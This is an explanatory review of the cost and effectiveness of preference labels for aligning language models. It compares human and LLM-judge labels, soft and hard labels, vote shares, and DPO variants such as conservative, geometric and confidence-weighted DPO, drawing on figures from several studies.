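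The synthetic conversations also had an advantage in form. The model that wrote them saw a sample conversation from Anthropic's dataset at each step, and the researchers filtered the results to match that dataset's lengths. The test prompts came from the same dataset. HelpSteer3 examples are about six times as long, so models trained on them had to learn from material that looked less like the test. Form can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's own training data did worse than HelpSteer3. (An appendix to the study describes the Anthropic data as used only for evaluation, which conflicts with that result.)

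The size of the generator matters most for the plateau. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic replies, and a stronger one might have raised the plateau or reached it at a different cost. HelpSteer3's late success could also be partly due to better replies, not only human judgement, because the models imitated the chosen replies before they learned from the comparisons. The study is good evidence about two ways of buying a complete dataset for a small model, but much weaker evidence about the labels on their own. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources didn't generally beat spending it all on the better one.

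### When comparing costs more than writing

People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that the opposite may be true for a language model. The model reads only the prompt before writing an answer, but it has to read the prompt, both responses and the judging instructions to compare two answers.

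Suppose each response has $L$ tokens, the prompt and judging instructions together have $I$, and the judge writes an explanation of $E$ tokens. Let $k$ be the price of writing a token divided by the price of reading one. Measured in the price of one token read, and ignoring the short user prompt, writing a response costs $kL$. Comparing two responses in both orders costs

$$2(I + 2L + kE) = 4L + 2I + 2kE$$

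Comparing is therefore always more expensive when $k$ is 4 or less, and $k$ was about 2 for both GPT-4 in 2023 and Qwen-3-32B in 2026. If a provider charges much more for writing than for reading, comparing can be cheaper when the responses are long and the judge's explanation is short.

Repeated judging makes the difference much larger. Banerjee and colleagues spent about one cent to have Qwen-3-32B compare a pair of replies 32 times. For the same money, Qwen could have generated more than 90 answers of 180 tokens each.

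Whether a developer should buy the answers instead depends on how well models learn from them. Sharma and colleagues tested this on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, using base models from several families. In the usual approach, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned through DPO from GPT-4's comparisons on the other 90%. For most base models, this raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points compared with imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better. When GPT-4 also supplied the answers for the first stage, its comparisons added little.

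The test should have favoured comparisons, because GPT-4 scored the final models with the same instructions it had followed when labelling. The researchers got similar results with Claude as the teacher and judge. Their explanation is that a comparison can only favour the better of the available answers. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, a teacher typically gave answers around the 80th percentile and a student around the 40th. Learning from 500,000 comparisons of its own answers improved the student, but it remained well below a student that had imitated the teacher.

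These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and the argument holds only if the teacher is clearly better than the student. A laboratory training the strongest model available has no such teacher, but it can still use comparisons to pick out the best of the model's own answers. Sharma and colleagues also caution against applying their result to human labels. People hired to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, even if they can recognise a good one.

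For a small model with a strong teacher, though, the finding casts doubt on what the labels in Banerjee and colleagues' study contributed. Their models imitated the chosen replies before DPO, and they report no run with randomly picked winners. Without one, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the judging, which cost $1,052.67, and how much came from the writing, which cost $15.56.

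## Are soft labels cheaper to generate than hard ones?

Whether a soft label costs more than a hard one depends on its source. A soft label from an automated judge costs no more if the developer can read the judge's token probabilities. If the judge reasons before answering, or its provider hides the probabilities, the developer has to run it many times or ask it to state a probability. With human raters, a soft label based on vote share requires several raters per pair, but one based on a single rater's strength of preference requires only one extra answer.

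| Label for one pair | Type | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probabilities, both orders, no reasoning | Soft (judge confidence) | $0.00017 |
| One verdict after reasoning | Hard | $0.0003 |
| 32 verdicts after reasoning | Soft (vote share of one judge) | $0.01 |
| One rater's choice | Hard | $0.67 |
| One rater's choice and its strength | Soft (preference strength) | $0.71 |
| Five raters' choices | Soft (vote share) | $3.35 |
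| 21 raters' choices | Soft (vote share) | $14 |

The judge is Qwen-3-32B, which compares chatbot conversations that Banerjee and colleagues generated. The cost of 32 verdicts comes from their study and uses their prices. The human figures are based on Lee and colleagues' estimate that one rater's comparison of Reddit summaries costs $0.67. We calculated the other figures ourselves.

### Reading a judge's probabilities

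Recording a judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" takes no more computation than recording only its choice. Banerjee and colleagues didn't label pairs this way, but we can estimate the cost. Their judge processed 957.73 million input tokens while comparing 105,882 pairs 32 times each, or about 283 tokens per comparison. At $0.29 per million tokens, the input for one comparison costs $0.000082, and a one-token answer adds less than a millionth of a dollar. Two comparisons, one in each order, cost about $0.00017. Labelling the whole set this way would have cost about $17 instead of $1,053.

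These soft labels also seem to be more accurate than hard labels from the same judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges. They compared each judge's most probable answer (the mode) with the average of all its possible answers, weighted by probability (the mean). They used RewardBench and MT-Bench; the latter is a set of chatbot answers with several human judgements for many pairs. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

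Much of the accuracy gained by using the mean score instead of the most probable score came from ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, without reasoning, its most probable score was the same for both responses in 35% of RewardBench pairs. In 69% of those tied pairs, the mean score was still higher for the right response. Counting a tie as half right, overall accuracy was 72.2% with the most probable score and 79.3% with the mean. For GPT-4o, accuracy was 84.0% with the most probable score and 88.0% with the mean.

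Probabilities can help even a developer who only wants hard labels. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B compared two responses in both orders and could also call a tie. Picking a verdict for each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities first and then picking a verdict gave 73.1%. When the two orders produce different winners, a developer can tell which preference was stronger from the probabilities but not from the verdicts alone.

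Wang and colleagues also compared judges' scores with the average of several people's choices on MT-Bench. Using the mean of GPT-4o's score distribution instead of the mode cut its mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097, so its soft labels were closer to the human average. The researchers didn't train any models on these labels.

### When the judge reasons first

Reasoning removes much of the information in a judge's probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of each judge's possible answers as a standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the average spread fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the spread fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so its probabilities after reasoning were almost always very close to 0 or 1.

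Reasoning didn't reliably make these judges more accurate either. When researchers used the mean of the judges' scores, the judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. GPT-4o was also slightly more accurate without it when choosing between two RewardBench responses (90.5% against 88.6%). Smaller models did need reasoning to choose between two responses. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. These judges date from 2024 and wrote only brief explanations. In the more recent experiments at Meta and Yale, longer reasoning made small judges agree more often with a larger one, so a developer may have good reason to want it.

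The developer then has to run the judge repeatedly to see how often its verdict changes. Banerjee and colleagues' judge wrote about 388 tokens per verdict on conversations, so one verdict cost $0.00031. Running it 32 times cost $0.0099, which is 60 times the estimate for reading probabilities without reasoning.

The 32 verdicts already contained a soft label: the share that each reply won. But the researchers kept only the majority winner, so a pair that split 17–15 got the same label as one that split 32–0. They also discarded 754 pairs that split 16–16. On average, 91.9% of the verdicts on a pair agreed with the majority, so a single verdict would have given the same hard label for about 92% of pairs at one thirty-second of the price. The other 31 verdicts would have been more useful if the training had used the vote shares.

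Averaging many runs doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled explanations, their judge agreed with human raters less often than with one. The judge evaluated each pair in both orders, so 16 explanations required 32 runs. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, that would have cost about $0.91 per pair, more than the estimated cost of a human label.

However, that result provides little evidence about the quality of the soft labels. The researchers turned the averaged probabilities into hard labels before comparing them with human choices, and they used only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident. They therefore tested whether averaging picks the right winner in clear cases, but soft labels are most useful when people disagree.

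Repeated runs also can't correct errors that a judge makes every time. Using many different judges should help with this, but Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that it helps surprisingly little. They gave 32 models three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the models' vote shares with those of a large group of people. Then they calculated how many randomly chosen people would have come equally close:

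$$\nu = \frac{J}{E}$$

Here $E$ is the average squared error of the models' vote shares, and $J$ is the expected squared error of using one random person's answer. With $m$ people the expected error is $J/m$, so a panel of judges with error $E$ is as accurate as $J/E$ people. The 32 judges matched 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. Adding more judges would hardly help because they share many errors. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would match only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people.

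If each judge cost as much as Qwen, the panel would cost about one cent per item, compared with roughly $2 for three human votes. Judges are still a much cheaper way to get that level of precision, but a developer who needs the precision of ten human votes can't get it by adding judges. These tasks didn't involve preferences, so the numbers may differ for chatbot responses. A single judge run 32 times would probably do worse than 32 different judges, because its runs share even more errors.

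Asking a judge to state a probability is cheaper than running it repeatedly, because the number takes only a few tokens. But Lail's experiment with dice showed that a judge can state high confidence when it has no relevant information.

### Vote shares from people

The cost of a human vote share depends on how precise it has to be. If a fraction $p$ of the target population prefers response A, the share among $n$ randomly chosen raters has a standard error of

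$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 70% of people prefer A to B, the standard error of the estimated share is about 0.20 with five raters and 0.10 with 21. In 17% of five-rater samples, all five would pick A, and the pair would get a label of 1 even though 30% of people prefer B.

At $0.67 a vote, labeling a single pair costs $3.35 with five raters and about $14 with 21. Halving the error again, to 0.05, would take 84 raters and cost about $56.

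Newer figures suggest votes can be cheaper. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per human label, for ten seconds to five minutes of work, although some of its annotators were authors who worked unpaid. At those prices, 21 votes would cost $2.10 to $14.70. However, the project had fewer than 20 annotators, so it couldn't have collected 21 independent votes on any pair. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, which would cover about 95 to 143 pairs at 21 votes each.

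### Asking one rater for more

A single rater can supply a soft label by adding a degree or a probability to the choice. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tested this on a different task, identifying what small, blurry images show. An earlier project had asked about 51 people per image to pick one category, such as "truck", and used their vote shares as soft labels. Collins and colleagues asked only about six people per image, but had each give the most likely category with its probability, an optional second category with its probability, and any categories that were clearly wrong. Models trained on the two sets of labels performed about equally well.

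The new form needed far fewer people but took more time in total. A person took a median of 32 seconds to fill it in, compared with about 1.8 seconds to choose a single category. Six people therefore spent 192 seconds on an image, while 51 people choosing a single category spent 92 seconds. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have no clear advantage once total time is counted. A shorter form that asked only for the top category and its probability would have worked nearly as well. They estimate that six people would take 77 seconds to fill it in, but this assumes that each of the five answers on the full form takes 6.4 seconds.

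Asking for a probability adds proportionally less time to preference labelling than to image labelling, because annotators spend most of their time reading. If it added 6.4 seconds to the lawyers' median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, each label would take about 6% longer and cost about 4 cents more than the current $0.67. A scale from "A much better" to "B much better" might add even less time, since one click records both the choice and its strength. These are rough estimates, because choosing a probability for a pair of answers may be easier or harder than choosing one for an image.

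Asking raters how sure they are can also reveal uncertainty that more votes would not. In an example from Collins and colleagues, every rater is 51% sure of the same category, so its vote share is 1, but the average of their stated probabilities is 0.51.

Different people may mean different things by the same number. To encourage more representative answers, Collins and colleagues asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers would respond. The resulting labels, like the numerical grades that Liu and colleagues propose, are therefore closer to predicted vote shares than to the participant's own view.

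Labelling software can also collect evidence of preference strength without asking raters for it, by recording how long they take to choose. People often choose faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trains reward models on such data. Some raters are faster than others, so it compares response times only within one rater's work or another group of similar comparisons. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give larger score differences to the faster ones.

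In simulations, this method matched a standard Bradley-Terry model using only 61–83% of the data. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the improvement came from the times. But the simulated times came from models in which stronger preferences lead to faster choices. In their experiments with language models, Kaufmann and colleagues instead used agreement between raters, which a developer has to pay several raters to measure. Real response times would be hard to interpret for long answers. A rater who spends two minutes on the necklace pair may have a strong preference but have needed the time to read all 356 words of the longer answer.

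### One random vote is noisy but unbiased

A developer with many pairs may not need a precise soft label for any one of them. Suppose a pair has the label $z$, where 1 means that A is better and 0 that B is better, and the model predicts a probability $q$ that A is better. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

$$\ell(z,q) = -z\log q - (1-z)\log(1-q)$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer A and the model predicts a 0.6 probability that a person prefers A. Training on the vote share gives a loss of $0.7 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 0.916 = 0.632$. Training on one randomly chosen person's vote gives a loss of 0.511 if they pick A and 0.916 if they pick B. Since 70% of people pick A, the average loss is also 0.632.

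This works for any prediction, because the loss is linear in the label. If a random vote $Z$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z,q)] = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = \ell(p,q)$$

With either kind of label, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts the true share, 0.7. A single vote is very noisy, but on average it doesn't push the model towards the wrong answer. More votes on the same pair reduce the noise without changing the expected target. In image experiments, Collins and colleagues got slightly better results by using one randomly chosen person's label at each training step than by using the average of all the labels.

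Liu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result in their work on graded labels. Any set of grades leads to the same expected loss if the labels average to the true share of people who prefer A. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, a form with a tie option would meet this condition if 60% of its labels were "A" (1) and 40% were ties (0.5). The result also applies to DPO. The condition is hard to meet in practice because the raters must represent the target population and changing the form must not shift the average.

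Majority labels don't meet the condition. If the true share preferring A is 0.7, the majority of five raters will pick A 84% of the time, and the majority of 21 will pick A 97% of the time. A reward model trained on many such pairs will learn to predict 0.84 or 0.97 instead of 0.7, so the two responses' scores will differ by 1.6 or 3.6 instead of 0.85. Using more raters per pair increases the error, because the minority is then less likely to win the vote. Majority voting suits a developer who only wants to know which response is more popular.

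### More pairs or more votes per pair?

If single votes are unbiased, a developer with a fixed budget can spread them over more pairs. Suppose the budget buys 12,000 votes and the developer wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two answers. If the true share averages 0.7 across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then one vote on each of 12,000 pairs gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.0042. Three votes on each of 4,000 pairs give 0.0049, and ten votes on each of 1,200 pairs give 0.0069. The error grows because, with fewer pairs, the estimate depends more on which pairs are included.

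The calculation changes if the pairs themselves are expensive. The best number of votes per pair is then approximately

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{W}{V} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{pair}}}{c_{\text{vote}}}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true share between pairs (0.04 in the example), $W$ is the average variance of a single vote on a given pair (0.17), and the two costs are those of making a pair and of buying one vote.

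Each of Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic pairs cost about $0.00015 to write. With human votes at $0.67, the formula gives a number far below 1, so the developer should buy one vote per pair. With Qwen's reasoned verdicts at $0.00031, it gives 1.4, so one or two verdicts would be best and 32 would be far too many. But if an expert charged $5 to write each prompt, five or six human votes per pair would be worth buying. The formula is only a rough guide, because a reward model has to learn much more than a single average.

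Experiments on other kinds of labels partly support spending the budget on more examples. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared several methods, each with a budget of 12,000 labels, on four language tasks, including detecting offensive posts and answering questions about news articles. For every model and task, labeling 12,000 examples once gave better results than labeling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority label. The average scores were 81.5 versus 80.4 for detecting offensive posts, and 58.7 versus 56.9 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

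Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise. They labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and used the other 2,000 labels to recheck the 1,000 examples that the model found hardest to fit. This scored 81.6 and 59.1 on the same two tasks, slightly better than labelling everything once. They compared single labels only with majority votes, so soft labels made from the share of three votes might have done better than their results suggest.

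Single labels work less well when raters make many mistakes. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also recommends labelling many examples once, but only if worker quality is above a threshold. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) studied models that compare poker hands and models that read handwritten digits, with deliberately added errors. As errors increased, relabelling old examples became more useful than adding new ones.

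Preference labels may well be noisy enough for this to matter. An individual lawyer favoured the higher-level legal memo only 67% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding checked pairs helped. This shows that a very large number of poor labels can be nearly useless, but not that repeated votes are the best way to check labels.

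There is also a theoretical argument for more precise labels. Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades lower an upper limit on how closely a model can fit random noise in its training data, which should help it do well on new pairs. But their proof compares datasets with the same number of pairs, and a developer who pays for finer labels may be able to afford fewer pairs.

Another way to put more effort into each label is to find better responses to compare. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends this when human labels are scarce. The rater picks the best of several candidates, and that response becomes the preferred one in the pair. When automated judges make labels cheap, the paper recommends fewer candidates and more pairs. It probably underestimates the extra work for raters, since it says that a knockout tournament can find the best of $N$ candidates in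 about $\log_2 N$ comparisons. But $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds, and finding the best of eight candidates takes three rounds and seven comparisons.

The number of different people who vote also matters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) analyses reward models that learn the preferences of individual raters. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many examples each one labels, and only adding new raters can reduce it. If the aim is to serve a wide range of users, ten thousand votes from 1,000 people are therefore likely to be more useful than ten thousand from 20.

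Testing a finished model can require many more votes per item than training does. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculates how many raters a reliable comparison needs. Depending on how the analysis treated raters, the best number of raters per item was 40 or 100 for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and 9 or 20 for a dataset on toxic language.

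A developer who has collected several votes per pair has reason to keep them, since a majority label is easy to compute later and the developer can then try training on both. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) show in a simplified theoretical model that training on all the individual labels can make it easier to get well-calibrated predictions. It also leads to faster learning if the developer's assumptions about how raters choose are roughly right. Training on majority labels is slower but less sensitive to those assumptions.

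## Do soft labels train better models than hard ones?

Several experiments have found that soft labels train better models than hard ones, usually by a few percentage points, but the effect depends heavily on the loss function. In one experiment, soft labels raised a model's win rate from 66% to 72% with one loss and cut it to 36% with another. Language models supplied most of the labels in these studies and judged most of the results, so there is less evidence about human preferences.

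### How a soft label enters the loss

When a hard label favours response A over response B, ordinary DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(h)$, where $h = \beta g_A - \beta g_B$ and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are how much training has raised each response's log-probability. The model's implied probability that A is better is $\sigma(h)$. The loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so training pushes this probability towards 1. A soft label instead gives a probability $p$ that A is better, with $p$ at least 0.5 if A again denotes the favoured response.

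Conservative DPO adds up the losses for the two possible orderings, weighted by the label:

$$L = -p \log \sigma(h) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-h)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $h$ is $\sigma(h) - p$, so training stops when the model's implied probability equals the label. For the necklace pair, with a label of 0.7 and $\beta = 0.1$, training stops when the short answer's log-probability has increased by 8.5 more than the long answer's.

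Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, proposed geometric DPO. They replace the probability of the chosen response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(A)^p \, \pi(B)^{1-p}$, and swap the two weights for the rejected response. After taking logarithms and subtracting, what remains is the ordinary score difference multiplied by $2p - 1$:

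$$L = -\log \sigma\big((2p-1)\,h\big)$$

A label of 0.5 makes the factor zero, so a tied pair has no effect on training. A label of 1 gives ordinary DPO.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, put the same factor outside the logarithm, which gives confidence-weighted DPO:

$$L = -(2p-1) \log \sigma(h)$$

If $p$ comes from a seven-to-three vote, conservative DPO trains on all ten votes. Confidence-weighted DPO in effect cancels the three minority votes against three majority votes and trains on the remaining four.

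The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes $h$ upwards. Training starts at $h = 0$, and at $h = 2$ the model's implied probability for A is 0.88.

| Loss | Push on $h$ | $p=0.95$, $h=0$ | $p=0.95$, $h=2$ | $p=0.55$, $h=0$ | $p=0.55$, $h=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1-\sigma(h)$ | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative | $p-\sigma(h)$ | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| Geometric | $(2p-1)(1-\sigma((2p-1)h))$ | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
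| Confidence-weighted | $(2p-1)(1-\sigma(h))$ | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The three losses for soft labels are identical at the start of training. They differ once training has changed the model, most of all on near-ties. If training on other pairs has raised $h$ to 2 on a pair with a label of 0.55, the conservative DPO loss has a gradient of 0.33 with respect to $h$, which pushes $h$ back down. Furuta and colleagues consider this correction unnecessary because two equally good answers don't need to be balanced.

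Of the three, only conservative DPO trained on vote shares gives the same average training signal as ordinary DPO trained on one random vote per pair. But Furuta and colleagues compared soft labels with thresholded labels, not with single votes.

### Six datasets and one judge

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. They computed each soft label from the judge's token probabilities, averaged over both orders of the two responses. For the hard labels, they used the same probabilities and marked the response with the higher one as the winner.

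For most existing pairs from Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful conversations, the judge was either almost certain or almost evenly split. To get more labels in between, the researchers paired the original winners with new responses from PaLM 2-L. They also used Plasma Plan, a dataset of human-written, step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie. Two further versions of Plasma Plan had fewer confident labels, and one of them, "Skewed", left out every label of 0.8 or more.

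PaLM 2-L then compared the trained models' responses with responses from GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

| Dataset | Before DPO | Ordinary | Conservative | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic helpful | 5.7 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Anthropic harmless | 31.5 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Plasma Plan | 24.5 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |
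| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 24.5 | 67.6 | 44.6 | 72.4 |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 24.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 | 68.9 |

Geometric DPO won most often on all six. The same change also improved two other losses related to DPO, and geometric DPO kept its lead on Plasma Plan with Google's open Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The gains were smaller on the original pairs, where few labels lay in the middle. On those pairs, geometric DPO won 6.4% of comparisons against GPT-4's Reddit summaries, slightly behind ordinary DPO's 6.7%.

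The win rates make the differences look larger than they are. PaLM 2-L gave each comparison a probability, and any probability of at least 50% counted as a win. The average probability on Plasma Plan was 55.9% for geometric DPO, 54.3% for ordinary DPO and 45.5% for conservative DPO. So geometric DPO's 6-point lead over ordinary DPO in win rate comes largely from narrow wins.

Furuta and colleagues ran each setting once, and some of the results are hard to explain except by chance. Without the confident labels, conservative DPO did better against GPT-4 (44.6%, up from 35.7%) but worse against PaLM 2-L's own plans (68.6%, down from 76.0%).

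The bigger problem is that the experiment relied on one model family at nearly every step. PaLM 2-L wrote many of the responses, labelled the pairs and judged the results, and the trained model was a smaller PaLM 2 model. A model that learned PaLM 2-L's preferences more exactly would score higher even if people didn't share them. In a check on Plasma Plan, PaLM 2-L agreed with people on 81.3% of comparisons. The experiment used no human vote shares, which the researchers left to future work.

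Plan length may also have affected the win rates. The judge's instructions called for complete and informative plans. In the two examples that Furuta and colleagues printed for these methods, conservative DPO's plans had 3 and 6 steps, ordinary DPO's had 6 and 8, and geometric DPO's had 7 and 11. Two examples are weak evidence, but the main win rates are not corrected for length.

### Why the best predictor wrote worse plans

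Of the three methods, conservative DPO predicted the judge's preferences most accurately on average. All three did well on pairs like those in training, with one plan by a person and the other by PaLM 2-L. On plans by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% and 66.3%. Geometric DPO's accuracy fell less.

Furuta and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between modelling preferences and writing answers. Suppose a model gives a dull answer a probability of 60% and a good answer 20%, and 70% of people prefer the good one. With $\beta = 1$, conservative DPO stops once it has multiplied the ratio of good to dull by $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$. The good answer is then 78% as probable as the dull one, up from 33%. The model has learned the preference exactly, but if it always writes its most probable answer, it still writes the dull one. Ordinary and geometric DPO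 would keep raising this ratio until the good answer became more probable.

The paper demonstrated this on a toy problem with 100 possible actions, some of which were common in the training data but poorly rewarded. Conservative DPO matched the data accurately but still gave the highest probability to poorly rewarded actions. The language models in the main experiment also used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which always picks the most probable next token.

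This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that training on accurate preferences produces models that write badly. The point where conservative DPO stops depends on $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.5$ in the same example, the ratio would rise 5.4-fold and the good answer would become more probable than the bad one. Furuta and colleagues report trying values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 for ordinary and geometric DPO on Plasma Plan, and getting the best results at 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. They ran conservative DPO at 0.1, the value that suited ordinary DPO. A smaller value might have closed much of the gap.

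Conservative DPO wasn't always the worst method. When the researchers used each method to train a single model on the helpful and harmless pairs together, conservative DPO beat PaLM 2-L's responses 72.7% of the time on helpfulness and 72.4% on harmlessness, compared with 71.6% and 70.3% for ordinary DPO. Geometric DPO had the highest win rate on both.

### Targets from a quality gap

A developer may have a score for each response instead of a probability for the pair. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, convert the gap between two scores, $m$, into a target with the Bradley-Terry formula:

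$$p = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly the target approaches 1 as the gap grows. With $\gamma = 1$, a gap of 0.25 gives a target of 0.56 and a gap of 3.25 gives 0.96. Kim and colleagues chose the $\gamma$ that best predicted preferences on held-out pairs.

They then put the target into the conservative DPO formula, the loss that did so badly on Plasma Plan. With this target, it did slightly better than ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4, margin matching raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on the chat test MT-Bench from 7.40 to 7.53 out of 10. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score from 7.41 to 7.58, but the score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model barely changed, from 6.09 to 6.10.

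The results may be opposite because the labels differed. Kim and colleagues could tune $\gamma$ until the targets worked well, whereas Furuta and colleagues used the judge's probabilities unchanged and deliberately gathered many between 0.7 and 0.9. With targets in that range, conservative DPO stops early. No experiment here varied the labels and the loss separately enough to confirm this explanation.

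After three passes through the data, the margin-matched model was still improving, while ordinary DPO had driven the scores of chosen and rejected responses sharply apart and its MT-Bench score had dropped. The margin-matched model's predicted probabilities were also much better calibrated on existing human preference data. When Kim and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many answers, standard reward models gave no further improvement beyond 64 answers, but those trained with margin matching kept improving results up to 256.

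One test used the Stanford dataset of human votes on Reddit. Training on hard labels lowered the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 6.49, while margin matching raised it to 7.23. Banerjee and colleagues had also found that hard labels from these votes made models worse, so part of the problem may be that hard labels treat a narrow lead in votes the same as a wide one. However, the dataset gives a difference in net votes rather than a vote share, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

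A simpler option is to discard doubtful labels, as Meta did for Llama 3. Kim and colleagues found that this could help on the Reddit votes but not on UltraFeedback, where ordinary DPO scored between 6.93 and 7.07 after they removed pairs with small gaps. The lowest score came from removing only the pairs with equal scores, which made up 6% of the data. It is hard to see why removing so few uninformative pairs would lower the score by 0.47 points, several times the gain from soft labels on the same dataset. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 on this test may therefore be mostly chance.

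Tied pairs can be more common than that. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found that the judge gave both responses the same score in about 17% of the UltraFeedback pairs they examined. Each of these pairs still has a winner in a hard-label dataset.

### One softness for every pair

Label smoothing is the crudest way to make soft labels. The developer replaces every 1 with the same slightly lower number, such as 0.9, so that training doesn't push score differences toward infinity. Conservative DPO began as a form of label smoothing. In Kim and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, smoothing by 0.1 or 0.2 lowered the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 7.40 to 7.12.

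Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, offer a theoretical reason why one constant is a poor choice. Suppose a fraction $q$ of people prefer A, and the developer has a single person's vote. With smoothing $\alpha$, the target is $1-\alpha$ if that person picks A and $\alpha$ if they pick B. The expected squared distance between this target and the true share is

$$q(1-\alpha-q)^2 + (1-q)(\alpha-q)^2$$

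which is lowest when $\alpha = 2q(1-q)$. If 95% of people prefer A, the best smoothing is 0.095. If 55% do, it is 0.495, which makes the target almost exactly a tie whoever votes. Without smoothing the target is right on average but very noisy. With heavy smoothing it is stable but biased towards 0.5.

A developer rarely knows $q$ for a pair, so Huang and colleagues group pairs by the model's confidence during training and set each group's smoothing to the fraction of its labels that contradict the model. In theory, this pulls the model's probabilities toward 50%, so that where 70% of people prefer A, the model settles at 58%. The method is therefore poorly suited to a developer who wants calibrated probabilities, though it may make training steadier.

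### A small annotator with a confidence score

Afzali and colleagues tested whether a weak model could replace most human labels. They trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model, as a reward model on 30% of the pairs in a human-labelled dataset. They used it to label the other 70%, then trained a larger model on those labels with confidence-weighted DPO. For comparison, they trained a model with ordinary DPO on human labels for all the pairs.

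The measure, gold reward accuracy, is how often a separate reward model scores the trained model's response above that of the same model before DPO. When the larger model was OPT-1.3B, confidence weighting averaged 68.8% across four datasets, against 66.4% for the full set of human labels. It scored higher on Anthropic's harmless pairs, its helpful pairs and Reddit summaries, but lower on the two Anthropic sets combined (69.9% against 71.9%). With a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as annotator and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as student, it scored higher on all four datasets, by 5.5 points on average. In a further test with 20% of the human labels, it scored 70.3% against 69.7%, a difference too small to mean much.

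These gains are surprising because the small annotators agreed with the human labels on only 61% to 69% of pairs. One likely reason for the gains is that each human label is a single noisy choice, while the annotator combines information from thousands of such choices. The annotator can also give little weight to pairs that contain no useful information. In one Anthropic pair, both responses read "You're welcome." The dataset still records a winner, but the annotator gave the pair a weight of 0.03.

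Several comparisons within the study suggest that the weighting itself helps. With hard labels, training on only the 30% of pairs about which the annotator was most confident worked better than training on all of them, and weighting every pair worked better still. With the Qwen models, weighting by $2p-1$, which falls to zero for ties, averaged 72.7% over three datasets, while weighting by $p$, which never falls below a half, averaged 69.4%.

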